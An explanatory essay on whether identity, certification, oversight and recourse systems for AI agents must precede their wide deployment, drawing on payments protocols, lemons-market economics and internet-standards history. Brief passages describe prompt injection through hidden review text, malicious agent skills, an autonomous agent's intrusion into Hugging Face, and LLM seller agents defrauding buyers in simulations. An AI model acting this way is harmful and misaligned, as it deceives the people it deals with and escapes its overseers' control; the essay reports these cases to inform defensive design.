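# Must Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents Come Before Large-Scale Deployment?

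## What trust infrastructure for AI agents is, and what building it first would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Trust infrastructure for AI agents means the shared systems, outside any one agent, that let people and organisations identify an agent, check claims about it, limit what it can do and get redress when it causes harm. Some writers call this a "trust layer". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls it "agent infrastructure" and describes nine kinds. It finds that existing systems provide at most part of what is needed for most of them.

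Companies did not wait for the rest of the trust infrastructure before deploying agents, which already shop, write software and do office work. Some people argue that the infrastructure must come before large-scale deployment, while others argue that good standards can only develop through use.

### An agent buys a plane ticket

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a flight to New York next Friday for under $400, and the agent buys the ticket from the airline's agent. Google's announcement of its Agent Payments Protocol, reprinted in 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers, gives a similar example, in which a user asks for a flight and a hotel in Palm Springs for $700 in total, and the user's agent deals with airline and hotel agents until it can book both at once.

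A simpler version has already happened. On 12 November 2026, four companies, including Mastercard and the travel-booking firm Travelport, announced that an AI agent had found, booked and paid for a real airline ticket, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The demonstration involved one unnamed airline, and the agent dealt with the airline's sales systems, not with another agent. The day before, United (2026) had announced that it would bar unauthorised third-party agents from its own platforms and from booking through travel agencies. United objected to customers sharing passwords with agents, to unintended purchases, and to automated check-in, because a human has to confirm that the bags contain no explosives. It also promoted its own app in the same statement, so security may not have been the only motive.

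The traveller's agent needs a way to connect to outside tools and data. A common one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Its designers left identity out of scope and added OAuth support later, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung note in *AI Identity* (2026).

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. If the airline supported it, the traveller could let the agent see past bookings without giving it access to the frequent-flyer miles. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but not a chain in which one agent passes authority to the next.

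The traveller might also install a skill, a downloadable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as filing refund claims. The skill's author is then supplying code to an agent that may have access to the traveller's accounts.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. For example, a hotel review could contain text, invisible to human readers, that directs the agent to a different flight or a thief's website.

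Payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, and the documentation of AP2, Google's payment protocol, starts from the fact that agents break this assumption. Airlines have the same difficulty. They need to know who or what is acting for the customer and what that agent may do, according to Hoyles, in *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, a presentation for the airlines' trade association IATA. Security engineers divide the problem into authentication, which proves who is making a request, and authorization, which decides what that party may do. For the ticket, the questions look roughly like this:

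| Party | Before the sale | If the ticket is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Whether the other agent really acts for the airline, and whether the fare is genuine | Who will cancel the ticket or pay compensation |
| Airline | Which person or company stands behind the agent, and what it may buy | Whether the customer approved this purchase |
| Card issuer | Whether the cardholder authorised this amount for this seller | Which party should bear the loss |
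| Company that supplies the traveller's agent | Whether the instructions come from the traveller or from an attacker | Whether the agent malfunctioned or someone hijacked it |

Now suppose the ticket is for the wrong Friday. The agent may have misread the request or followed a prompt injection. The airline's agent may have offered one flight and sold another. A thief may have used the traveller's login. Each explanation would make a different party responsible for the loss, and nobody can tell which is right without records that all sides accept. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists what the law must be able to establish for every act of an agent: the legal person it acts for, that person's authority (including any passed from agent to agent) and legal capacity, and the resulting rights and obligations. The paper adds that the answers must come as fast as the agent acts, in a form a court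 can rely on.

The November demonstration dealt with part of this in advance. The user approved the exact booking and price, the agent never saw the card number, and any mismatch between the approval and the transaction would have stopped the payment. Mastercard's *verifiable intent* describes the underlying record as cryptographic proof of authorization for consumers, merchants and card issuers. Google's protocol uses signed "mandates" for the same purpose, as *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments* explains. But if the agent proposed the wrong Friday and the traveller approved it without checking, the record proves the approval, and the traveller probably has to keep the ticket.

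### Attribution, interaction and response

Addressing the questions in the table requires three kinds of system. Chan and colleagues sort their nine components by the functions these systems serve, which they call attribution (establishing who and what an agent is), interaction (shaping its dealings with others) and response (repairing the damage afterwards).

Attribution begins with identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them. Someone verifies that person's identity and then ties it to the agent, much as a registry ties a number plate to a driver. If an agent books a flight, the name on the ticket is not enough, because the passenger may not be the person who controls the agent. The link need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it when needed, as internet providers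 do in criminal investigations. They also concede that any such scheme collects personal data and could discourage whistleblowers.

Monitoring cannot replace this link. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and "still have no defendant"; a legal claim needs a path from the action to the agent and from the agent to a legal person. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains why that path is hard to find after the harm. The affected service sees accounts and network traffic, but these do not identify the agent's vendor or the account behind the agent. When an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face contained the intrusion and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately discovered odd activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack.

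Certification, also part of attribution, covers making, checking and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it may use, how much it may do without asking a human, and whether it deletes passport details after use. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by the firms they certify, and that researchers are still working out how to give meaningful guarantees about agents' behaviour.

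An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent, which is the model plus the memory, tools and history that belong to one user. The ID can carry certificates and a link to a legal identity. With IDs, an airline and a hotel could discover that the same agent had caused trouble at both. OAuth tokens do not allow this because each token works with only one service. Many organisations lack anything comparable even for their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as having separate identities and 45.6% run them on shared keys.

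The interaction components concern the sale itself. An agent channel separates agent traffic from other traffic, so the airline could close that channel during an attack while human customers kept booking. Banks and airlines now struggle to tell customers from their AI assistants, as Smalley reported in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (2026). An oversight layer monitors what an agent does and lets someone intervene. The approval step in the Travelport demonstration is a modest example. Oversight works only while people pay attention, and people who see too many warnings stop reading them.

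Inter-agent communication supplies the common message rules and addresses that let the two agents find each other and negotiate. Commitment devices enforce the agents' agreement. In escrow, for example, a third party would hold the traveller's money until the airline issued the ticket. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, could also do this, but only if it had a reliable digital source for the facts the agreement depends on.

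Response has two components, incident reporting and rollbacks. Incident reporting gathers accounts of harm from people and agents. It matters because the company behind the traveller's agent cannot see what a malicious message from that agent did to the airline's agent. Rollbacks void or undo an agent's actions, for example by having the airline cancel the ticket and the card issuer return the money. US federal law already lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, though it is less clear how this applies to a mistake by an agent with real authority. Sellers may resist rollbacks because they cannot plan around orders that might be cancelled, and easy reversal could make users and developers careless. A rollback also cannot help a traveller who has missed a funeral, so recourse has to include compensation as well. Chan and colleagues are clear that their tools do not settle who should pay,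 which remains a matter for law.

### How it differs from training the agent

All of these systems are outside the agent. Developers also work on the agent, training it to follow instructions and resist attacks. Chan and colleagues compare the two approaches to road safety, where training improves individual drivers, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras constrain every driver, trained or not. The airline did not train the traveller's agent and has few ways to find out how well it was trained.

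*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) measured what outside checks add. The study staged 14 kinds of attack in a simulation of two organisations, using agents built on five different models. Some models refused an attack that others carried out. With checks on identity, certificates, configuration and permissions all switched on, the share of attacks contained rose from 43% to 84%, and each request took about 174 millionths of a second longer. The clearest gain was against attacks that secretly replaced the approved model with another, all of which succeeded without the checks and failed with them. These results come from the designers' own simulated tests of their system, and the checks do not address prompt injection hidden in the data that a request carries. The airline would still depend on the agent's own resistance to such injection, or on some other defence.

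### Three claims about what must come first

"Trust infrastructure must come first" can mean several things, and people who say it often slide from one to another.

The adoption claim is a prediction that agents will not spread without the infrastructure, because people and companies will refuse to deal with them. Chan and colleagues write that barriers such as a lack of recourse could hinder beneficial adoption, and they note that online commerce came to rely on HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections. United's ban fits the prediction. So does a comment by Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, who is quoted in *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) as saying that when buyers commit money, "that trust bar just suddenly raises quite significantly".

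The harm claim is that agents will spread even without the infrastructure and do damage it would have prevented. Chan and colleagues observe that barriers that deter a cautious airline may not deter a fraudster. The damage would justify delaying deployment only if the infrastructure could prevent it and it outweighed what people lose by waiting.

The retrofit claim is that safeguards cannot be added well to a system already in wide use. The reason is path dependence, meaning that early design choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. Any network can announce a route it does not have. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider accidentally took YouTube down worldwide this way, yet networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version. Airlines could end up in the same position.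 If most of them accepted agents that log in with borrowed passwords, an airline that required a better method would lose bookings until the others followed.

These claims support different policies. If the adoption claim is true, nobody needs to hold agents back, because buyers and sellers will do so on their own, and firms that want the sales will have a reason to build the missing infrastructure. The harm claim alone is a reason to build the infrastructure soon, but not to build it first unless the early harm is too grave to repair. The retrofit claim is a reason to build it first even when each early harm is small.

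In practice, building trust infrastructure first would mean keeping agents out of some activities until a minimum set of systems existed. United can do that on its own platforms. Doing it across the industry would require agreement on which of the nine components belong in that minimum set, and Chan and colleagues decline to rank them. It would also require some control over agents that people run on their own machines.

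### What counts as large-scale

"Large-scale" is also vague. It may refer to the number of users. In the IATA survey that Hoyles presents, 49% of more than 10,000 travellers had used AI to plan or book travel. That is large-scale use by this measure, but where the AI only suggests a destination, a mistake does the traveller very little harm.

"Large-scale" may instead refer to the stakes. One agent with authority over an airline's refunds could matter more than a thousand that compare fares, and Mills notes that refund errors can bring significant regulatory penalties. Oversight and rollbacks would be worth having at that airline even if no other company used agents.

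Or it may mean that agents with different owners deal with each other, as in the ticket example. Nguyen and Husain point out that the lack of a verifiable identity matters only once a request arrives from another organisation, because every agent inside a single deployment is trusted by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the hardest setting, an open environment in which no authority issues identities to everyone. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents but has no incentive to cover anyone else's, and agents that people host themselves have no such issuer. An agent could therefore cheat the airline and later return under a different identity.

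The three claims may each be stronger under some meanings than others. If the adoption claim is about agents spending money with strangers' agents, millions of people asking an AI for flight ideas would be poor evidence against it. The retrofit claim looks strongest when agents deal with strangers' agents. A company can order changes to its own badly secured agents, but no single airline can replace a protocol that all its customers' agents use.

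## The case for building trust infrastructure before agents spread

Most people who want trust infrastructure built before agents spread are enthusiastic about agents. They expect large numbers of agents with different owners to deal with each other soon, and they think the rules for those dealings will be much harder to set once that happens. Several also run or help write the systems they recommend.

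### Who makes the case

Chiu (2025), in *Trust at Machine Speed*, compares AI agents with London's banks in the 1770s. Every bank sent clerks to every other bank each day to settle cheques, and as the number of cheques grew, so did the errors, disputes and failed settlements. Clerks from rival banks started meeting at a tavern, the Five Bells on Lombard Street, to exchange their cheques. Over the following decades the meetings turned into a formal clearinghouse, which verified membership, standardised how banks communicated transactions, and guaranteed that agreed payments went through. Chiu wants an independent body to do similar work for agents. It would check that an agent's owner has the authority and resources the agent claims, monitor negotiations for contradictions, and provide enforcement and recourse afterwards.

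Chiu studies hidden failures in AI models and is asking for more such research, though the essay promotes no product. The banking history supports building trust infrastructure early, but it is weaker support for building it before agents spread. Chiu writes that the bankers "did not wait for the system to collapse", but they acted only after heavy use of cheques had caused disputes, and their tavern meetings came decades before the formal institution. The banks also already knew each other, which made their problem easier than that of an airline that gets a request from an unknown agent.

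*Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) describes the lack of safeguards as a "governance debt" that companies built up by rushing to release agents. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and accounts. Riley cites findings that 12–20% of the skills in OpenClaw's repository and similar repositories are intentionally harmful. Since no filter is likely to catch them all, Riley proposes a whitelist of software that a trusted institution has vetted. The institution would check who made the software, whether the user authorised it and how it handles personal data.

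Riley heads the Data Transfer Initiative, which already uses its Data Trust Registry to ask these questions about services that move personal data. Millions of people started using OpenClaw without any of these protections, and Riley accepts in the article that they trusted it enough to try it. This is evidence against the adoption claim, but the example better supports the harm claim.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar writes that agent commerce will "keep hitting the same ceiling", with real deployments but hesitation whenever the stakes are high. Shikiar proposes consent that others can verify. Each agent would carry cryptographic proof of what it is and who deployed it, the user would set limits on what it may do, and every action would be traceable to a person who can withdraw permission. Shikiar is chief executive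 of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords. FIDO would be well suited to manage such a standard.

One of Shikiar's own comparisons weakens the prediction. US payment cards long relied on magnetic stripes, which had no security for individual transactions. People kept using the cards, and the industry moved to chips only after heavy fraud losses.

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are more moderate. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, they object that early deployments put features before security and that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. But they call the rush to deploy "understandable", and NIST's project on agent identity is meant to speed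 up adoption. They argue for better practice during deployment and do not ask anyone to delay. They also warn that constant permission requests wear out users' attention, which is a problem for Shikiar's plan.

*Trusted AI* (Pentland, 2026) focuses on trade and finance, where large numbers of agents could cause bank runs, price wars or market collapses even if every agent is legal. Pentland belongs to a group of academics working out the details of a US-China agreement on trustworthy agents in these fields, and predicted in the book *Shared Wisdom* that such work would start with trade and finance.

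*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains how agents could destabilise a market without any of them being dishonest. If one energy supplier cuts its price slightly, a large population of shopping agents may switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response, the agents all leave for the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. Identity checks would not stop this, though compulsory delays and automatic trading halts might. The harm claim probably comes closest to justifying building infrastructure first in finance, because a bank run can do damage that is very hard to reverse. Even so, Pentland assumes agents will spread and describes the challenge as inventing solutions quickly enough.

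### Unknown agents and the market for lemons

The most developed argument for the adoption claim comes from economics. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality, even if every trade would benefit both sides. Sellers of used cars know whether a car is good or a "lemon" and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

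Akerlof's numerical example shows an extreme case. The quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner but 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. Buyers won't pay *p* for that, or any price above 2, so no cars are sold. If buyers could see each car's quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated customers lose and the honest business it drives away.

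To apply this to agents with invented numbers, suppose a merchant gains $5 from a sale to an honest agent and loses $95 on a sale to a dishonest one, for instance because the payment was fraudulent. The merchant cannot tell them apart. If the honest share is *p*, the merchant breaks even when 5*p* = 95(1 − *p*), or *p* = 95%, so it will deal with unknown agents only if more than 95% are honest. If a system of recourse recovers 80% of each loss, a bad sale costs $19 and the threshold falls to 19/24, or about 79%.

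| Share of agents that are honest | Average result per sale without recourse | Average result if recourse recovers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | +$3.00 | +$4.52 |
| 95% | $0.00 | +$3.80 |
| 90% | −$5.00 | +$2.60 |
| 80% | −$15.00 | +$0.20 |
| 75% | −$20.00 | −$1.00 |

The collapse can happen in stages. If 90% of customers are honest and there is no recourse, the merchant could break even by adding a $5 fee to every agent purchase. Honest customers can avoid the fee by buying the item themselves, but thieves have no reason to leave. If half of the honest customers leave, the honest share drops to 82% and the fee has to rise to about $13, which drives away more honest customers.

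But by the same arithmetic, a mostly honest ecosystem can grow without safeguards. If 98% of agents are honest, the merchant makes an average of $3 a sale and has no reason to wait for a standard. The share of honest agents a merchant needs also depends heavily on what it sells. A merchant that gains $5 from a good sale and loses $5 on a bad one profits if just over half of agents are honest. Agents could therefore spread through cheap, low-risk purchases long before anyone trusted them with expensive ones, which is close to the ceiling Shikiar describes.

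Advocates can reply that if merchants accept unknown agents when 98% are honest, the easy money will attract thieves, and the honest share may fall towards the point where merchants stop accepting them. That is plausible, but it depends on thieves arriving faster than defences. Someone also has to fund recourse, which in the example covers $76 of each loss. If an insurer provides the money, merchants as a group still pay for the fraud through their premiums, and recovering it from the thief requires knowing who the thief is.

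Akerlof's paper also describes how guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences "arise to counteract" uncertainty about quality. It allows for government action in some cases and warns that private solutions can concentrate power. The theory does not require these institutions to exist before trade begins. Merchants might accept agents only from two or three well-known companies, which would let agents spread but shut out small developers.

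*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the same reasoning to competence. MCP and A2A (a protocol for agents to call each other) let an agent advertise a skill such as summarising contract clauses, but the listing has no field for how often the agent gets it right. A careful provider pays for testing and better models, publishes the same listing as a careless one, and earns nothing extra. Mittal proposes that providers publish evidence for their claims, that callers set test tasks with known answers, and that the network keep a record of past results. These measures work if providers lose more than they gain by overclaiming. The argument is theoretical, with no new measurements. Mittal also intends the system to spread gradually, alongside agents that don't use it. If it can, it doesn't have to be finished before deployment.

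Simulations provide some evidence on whether markets of AI agents collapse. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets in which four GPT-5.1 agents sold a service to four others. Like a car mechanic, the seller knew whether the customer's problem was big or small, and the customer did not. Sellers could do too little, do too much, or charge for work they had not done. When the agents met only once, most markets broke down. The exceptions were markets where a liability rule forced sellers to solve the problem and those where the researchers instructed sellers to care about overall welfare.

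Over 16 rounds, however, most customers entered the market even without a liability rule, because prices fell. Sellers not instructed to care about others kept defrauding them. Customers focused on price and largely ignored sellers' incentives. Letting them recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects on honesty. So the one-off markets fit the adoption claim, but the repeated ones fit the harm claim because agents kept trading despite the fraud.

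The lemons argument does little to support the claim that trust infrastructure is hard to add later. In Akerlof's model, a collapsed market revives as soon as buyers can see quality. If a merchant stopped accepting agents this year and good recourse arrived next year, the merchant could start accepting them again.

### Early choices that are hard to reverse

The claim that trust infrastructure will be hard to retrofit assumes that early choices constrain later ones. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that early design and governance choices can create "enduring path dependencies", and that the opportunity to set effective rules may not last. Their example is the internet, whose first protocols served a small, trusted community. The report is mainly about the most capable AI models, so applying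 this principle to agent identity extends it beyond the report's main subject.

The extension is fairly easy to make with the habits that Fisher and Galluzzo describe. The fastest way to get an agent working is often to give it a user's password or a long-lived API key, a string of characters that lets in any software that has it. Neither shows which agent made a request. Services that want agents' business accept these credentials, and developers write tools that depend on them. A service that requires a safer method then loses business, like the airline that refuses borrowed passwords. Developers, in turn, gain little from supporting the safer method until services require it.

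How strongly this applies depends on whether one party controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Inside a company, NIST judges that existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 can already handle many cases, and management can order their adoption. Consumer agents are harder because a bank has little or no control over what its customers run, and FIDO's work on credentials for these agents is still at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo think people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Companies may also commit to one vendor's identity system and find that it doesn't work with others, a risk that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* raises for shared marketplaces. The paper also suggests that agents could settle into informal conventions that later agents would have to follow, though nobody has yet observed this at scale.

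Path dependence is a reason to act early, but it is not a guide to which design to choose. A badly designed identity system would be as hard to remove as shared passwords and might expose personal data for decades. Bommasani and colleagues want early safeguards that can still adapt as the technology changes. They also note that developers can test frontier AI in isolation and control its deployment more closely than anyone could with the internet. This is less true of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw.

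Chiu wrote in 2025 that no agent had an interaction history longer than about a year and that the window for deliberate design was "open but narrowing". OpenClaw came out in January 2026 and soon had millions of users, so the window for personal agents has probably narrowed further.

### Agents that can return under a new name

Attribution gives agents' owners a reason to be honest, because cheating can lose them future business. Suppose a shopping agent's owner makes $2 on each honest purchase and could make $95 by cheating once (these figures are also invented). If cheating permanently ruins the agent's reputation, honesty earns more as long as the owner expects at least 48 more purchases. But if the owner can give the agent a new identity for free, they can take the $95 and carry on buying as before, so no amount of future business makes honesty the better choice. *Risks and Controls for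 Multi-Agent Systems* identifies this problem in open environments.

Free names also let agents manipulate reputation systems. One agent can register many identities, have them praise each other, and look to a newcomer like a popular, well-reviewed business. Researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found more than 1.5 million agents but evidence of only about 17,000 people behind them. Identity binding would help because reputation systems could then discount reviews that trace back to the same owner. The technical standards for the credentials this requires are mature, but no widely trusted body exists to issue them, and revoking them reliably is still a problem.

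Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested an alternative to relying on a seller's reputation. In their simulated market, seller agents running on GPT-4o chose both the actual quality of their products and the quality they advertised. Buyers saw the advertisement and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. With ratings alone, sellers exploited the system and misrepresented their goods. Deception fell when the researchers let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could challenge the claim for a fixed fee and collect the deposit if the claim was false.

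A deposit works even if nobody knows who the seller is, because the money is already in escrow. This weakens the case that identity has to come first. But the simulation settled every challenge correctly, which wouldn't happen in real disputes over a hotel room or a legal summary. GPT-4o is also an old model, and stronger agents might find ways around the rule. A deposit also covers damage only up to the amount deposited.

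The attribution argument supports the harm claim most clearly, since it explains why cheating would persist. It also gives some support to the adoption claim, because a cautious merchant who can't tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer must suspect both. Whether it supports the retrofit claim depends on the setting. A marketplace operator can later require every agent to register under a verified owner and expel those that refuse, but nobody has that power on the open internet.

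### Honest agents that misunderstand each other

Even honest agents can fail, through what Chiu calls "semantic drift". In Chiu's example, a laboratory's agent asks a supplier's agent for 500 units of a chemical at $12 each. The supplier's agent confirms "the order" but has matched it to a catalogue entry with a slightly different purity. The two then agree on delivery and payment, and both logs show agreement at every step. The laboratory discovers the mistake when the wrong chemical arrives or, worse, after it has spoiled an experiment.

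Identity binding would not have prevented it, because both agents are who they say they are, both have authority to trade, and neither is trying to cheat. In the earlier example, the merchant makes an average of $2 a sale if 97% of agents are honest. If misunderstandings spoil another 3% of sales at the same cost of $95 each, the merchant loses an average of $1 a sale. Errors also accumulate when agents delegate to each other. Mittal calculates that if each of three agents in a chain is right 85% of the time, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

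Some remedies are simple. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that marketplaces define key terms such as "delivery", that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before committing, and that a cooling-off period follow. In its example, a company mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above $10,000. A final confirmation before the purchase would have caught the error.

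Chiu's more ambitious proposal, monitoring negotiations for drift as they happen, would be hard to build before agents are deployed. Chiu acknowledges that researchers have no way to measure how far two agents' understandings have diverged over a long exchange. They also lack methods for verifying that an agent will keep a commitment when the same input can produce different outputs, and companies may refuse to show their negotiations to an outside monitor. A rule that agents must wait for this part of the infrastructure would have no clear end date. Researchers would probably also need records of real negotiations to develop the measurements, which will exist only if companies let agents negotiate.

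## The case for letting standards follow deployment

Many of those who would let agents spread before setting standards are protocol engineers. Most of them think safeguards matter, but they doubt that anyone can choose the right ones before agents are in wide use, and they expect a protocol with many safeguards to lose to a simpler one.

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who created MCP at Anthropic, put this view into practice. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), an interview a few months after the release, they described keeping authorization "fairly minimal" and adding to it when users ran into practical problems. They said a feature is easy to add later, but removing one breaks the software that relies on it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Design principles*, the maintainers now accept a proposal only if it has a working prototype, and they prefer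 to standardise patterns that have already proved useful.

Technology-policy writers call a broader version of this view permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be free to try new things without getting approval first. Hemanth HM writes in *RFCs vs. READMEs* that today's agent ecosystem would not exist if everyone had waited for a committee to define "tool use". Hemanth HM is a machine-learning manager at PayPal and also works within a standards body, as a delegate to the committee that standardises JavaScript.

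### Learning from use

The main argument for letting standards follow deployment is that designers cannot tell which safeguards matter until people use a system, partly because people use it in ways nobody planned.

MCP's first version only connected programs on a single computer. Soria Parra explains in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026) that authorization hardly mattered there because a program that someone runs on their own machine already has full access to it. Remote servers did need authorization, and the team chose OAuth, then found that it was mostly designed for applications and services with an existing relationship, whereas MCP lets any application connect to any server. The team solved this with dynamic client registration, an OAuth feature that lets an application register with a service it has never connected to before. According to a passage that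 Willison (2025) quotes, "practically nobody" had implemented this feature before MCP. A committee designing agent authorization in early 2024 would probably have started from ordinary OAuth and hit the same problem later.

The creators also failed to foresee that a server would sometimes need to get an answer from the human user and prevent the model from supplying it. MCP now has a feature for this, called elicitation, which an airline would want when asking a traveller to confirm a fare.

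Models also improve faster than protocols change. MCP's design principles warn against adding permanent structure to work around a weakness that future models may not have. A rule that a human must approve every step might suit today's agents but needlessly hinder later ones. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* says that "no one really knows" what it will mean to have millions of agents acting online.

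But some of the lessons were available before deployment. Soria Parra describes malicious MCP servers as a classic supply-chain attack, in which people download harmful code from a source they trust, and says software registries have always had this problem. The creators knew about this threat when they released the protocol, but they had no solution. In the 2025 interview they said that vetting servers was "very much top of mind" and that they didn't have an answer yet.

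Adding to the text of a specification is easy, but a new paragraph does not secure a server that someone has already set up without authorization. The owner has to change the server, and the applications that connect to it may have to change too.

### How TCP/IP beat OSI

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, has a motto that supports learning from use, "rough consensus and running code". It comes from a 1992 talk in which David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, rejected "kings, presidents and voting". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus*, explains that engineers should not let one individual dictate a decision, settle it by a vote, or make it "in a vacuum without practical experience". Consensus is rough because the group seeks everyone's consent but can go ahead despite some dissent. Running code matters because the IETF values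 experience over theoretical models, though Resnick warned on the IETF's mailing list in 2013 that working software is not "magical" and that engineers still have to judge whether the design is right.

The engineers' best-known evidence is the failure of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of networking standards that committees spent more than a decade designing. OSI lost to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on. The historian Andrew Russell tells the story in *OSI*, an article in IEEE Spectrum.

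In 1975 an international group of network researchers submitted a design to the world's telecommunications standards body, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Vint Cerf, the group's chairman, resigned and joined Bob Kahn at ARPA, the US defence research agency, where they developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors. Many of the remaining researchers joined the OSI effort, which began in 1977 at the International Organization for Standardization.

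OSI divided networking into seven layers, and each standard had to pass four stages of approval. Computer engineers wanted every packet of data to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted a connection set up in advance, much like a phone call. The committees could not agree, so they included both, which made OSI bigger and more complicated. IBM's delegates skilfully steered the work to suit IBM. Even so, OSI looked certain to win. The committees published OSI's overall model in 1984, and in 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered government agencies to buy only OSI-compatible computers after August 1990. Almost every other government actively opposed adopting the internet, according to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015).

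By then TCP/IP worked and was free, while equipment makers had to buy the OSI standards from the standards body on paper, one copy at a time. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. The OSI project collapsed in the mid-1990s.

*A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) attributes much of the difference to how the two groups made decisions. OSI required unanimity, so its standards included everything on everyone's wish list. The internet's engineers kept only what nearly all of them wanted, and tended to build prototypes while they wrote the specifications. An identity standard for agents could easily grow the way OSI's standards did, with banks, airlines, AI companies and privacy regulators each adding requirements.

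However, TCP/IP won partly because ARPA funded and enforced its adoption. ARPA paid for researchers to build it into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 it also stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP or lose their connection. Russell later titled a book chapter on this history *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014). He argues that the internet's designers could move quickly because they had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department. Crocker counters that central funding did not mean central decisions, and that independent participants still had to reach agreement day by day. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) thinks Russell's article focuses too much on the standards process and that TCP/IP's head start was a "Big Deal", since a network with more users is more useful to each of them.

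The OSI story is therefore good evidence against design by a large committee with conflicting interests, but weaker evidence against early design of safeguards by a small group with the money and authority to get people to adopt them.

Bradner (2006), in *Internet architecture*, recalls that Clark also used the talk to urge the IETF to deal with "distant elephants" such as security and addressing. Addressing was very slow to fix. Engineers angrily rejected an OSI protocol as a replacement in 1992 and defined their own, IPv6, in 1996. It carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013.

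### Why some protocols spread

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008; RFC 5218) uses eight case studies to work out why some protocols catch on. It carries weight because it came from the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term design.

"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) defines a successful protocol as one that meets its original goals and is widely deployed. It identifies two factors that matter most at the start. The first is meeting a real need, with benefits that exceed the costs, ideally for each organisation that has to change something. The second is incremental deployability, meaning that early adopters benefit before everyone else has joined. Free code and open specifications help when rival protocols are otherwise similar. Good technical design has very little effect on initial success.

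Security appears only in a separate list of factors behind "wild" success, when people use a protocol for far more purposes, or on a far larger scale, than its designers intended. The other factors on that list are extensibility and the absence of a hard limit on growth. Thaler and Aboba explain that attackers often take no interest in a protocol until it is popular enough to be a useful target. Five of their cases show the pattern:

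| Protocol | Clear benefit | Could spread gradually | Initial threats dealt with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP and HTML (web pages) | Yes | Yes | No: passwords travelled unencrypted | Wild success |
| SSH (secure remote login) | Yes | Yes | No: attackers could intercept connections | Success |
| WEP (early Wi-Fi encryption) | Yes | Yes | No | Wide use, then replacement |
| WAP (early mobile web) | Unclear | Poorly | Unknown | Failure |
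| Multicast between networks (one stream to many receivers) | Unclear | Poorly | No | Failure |

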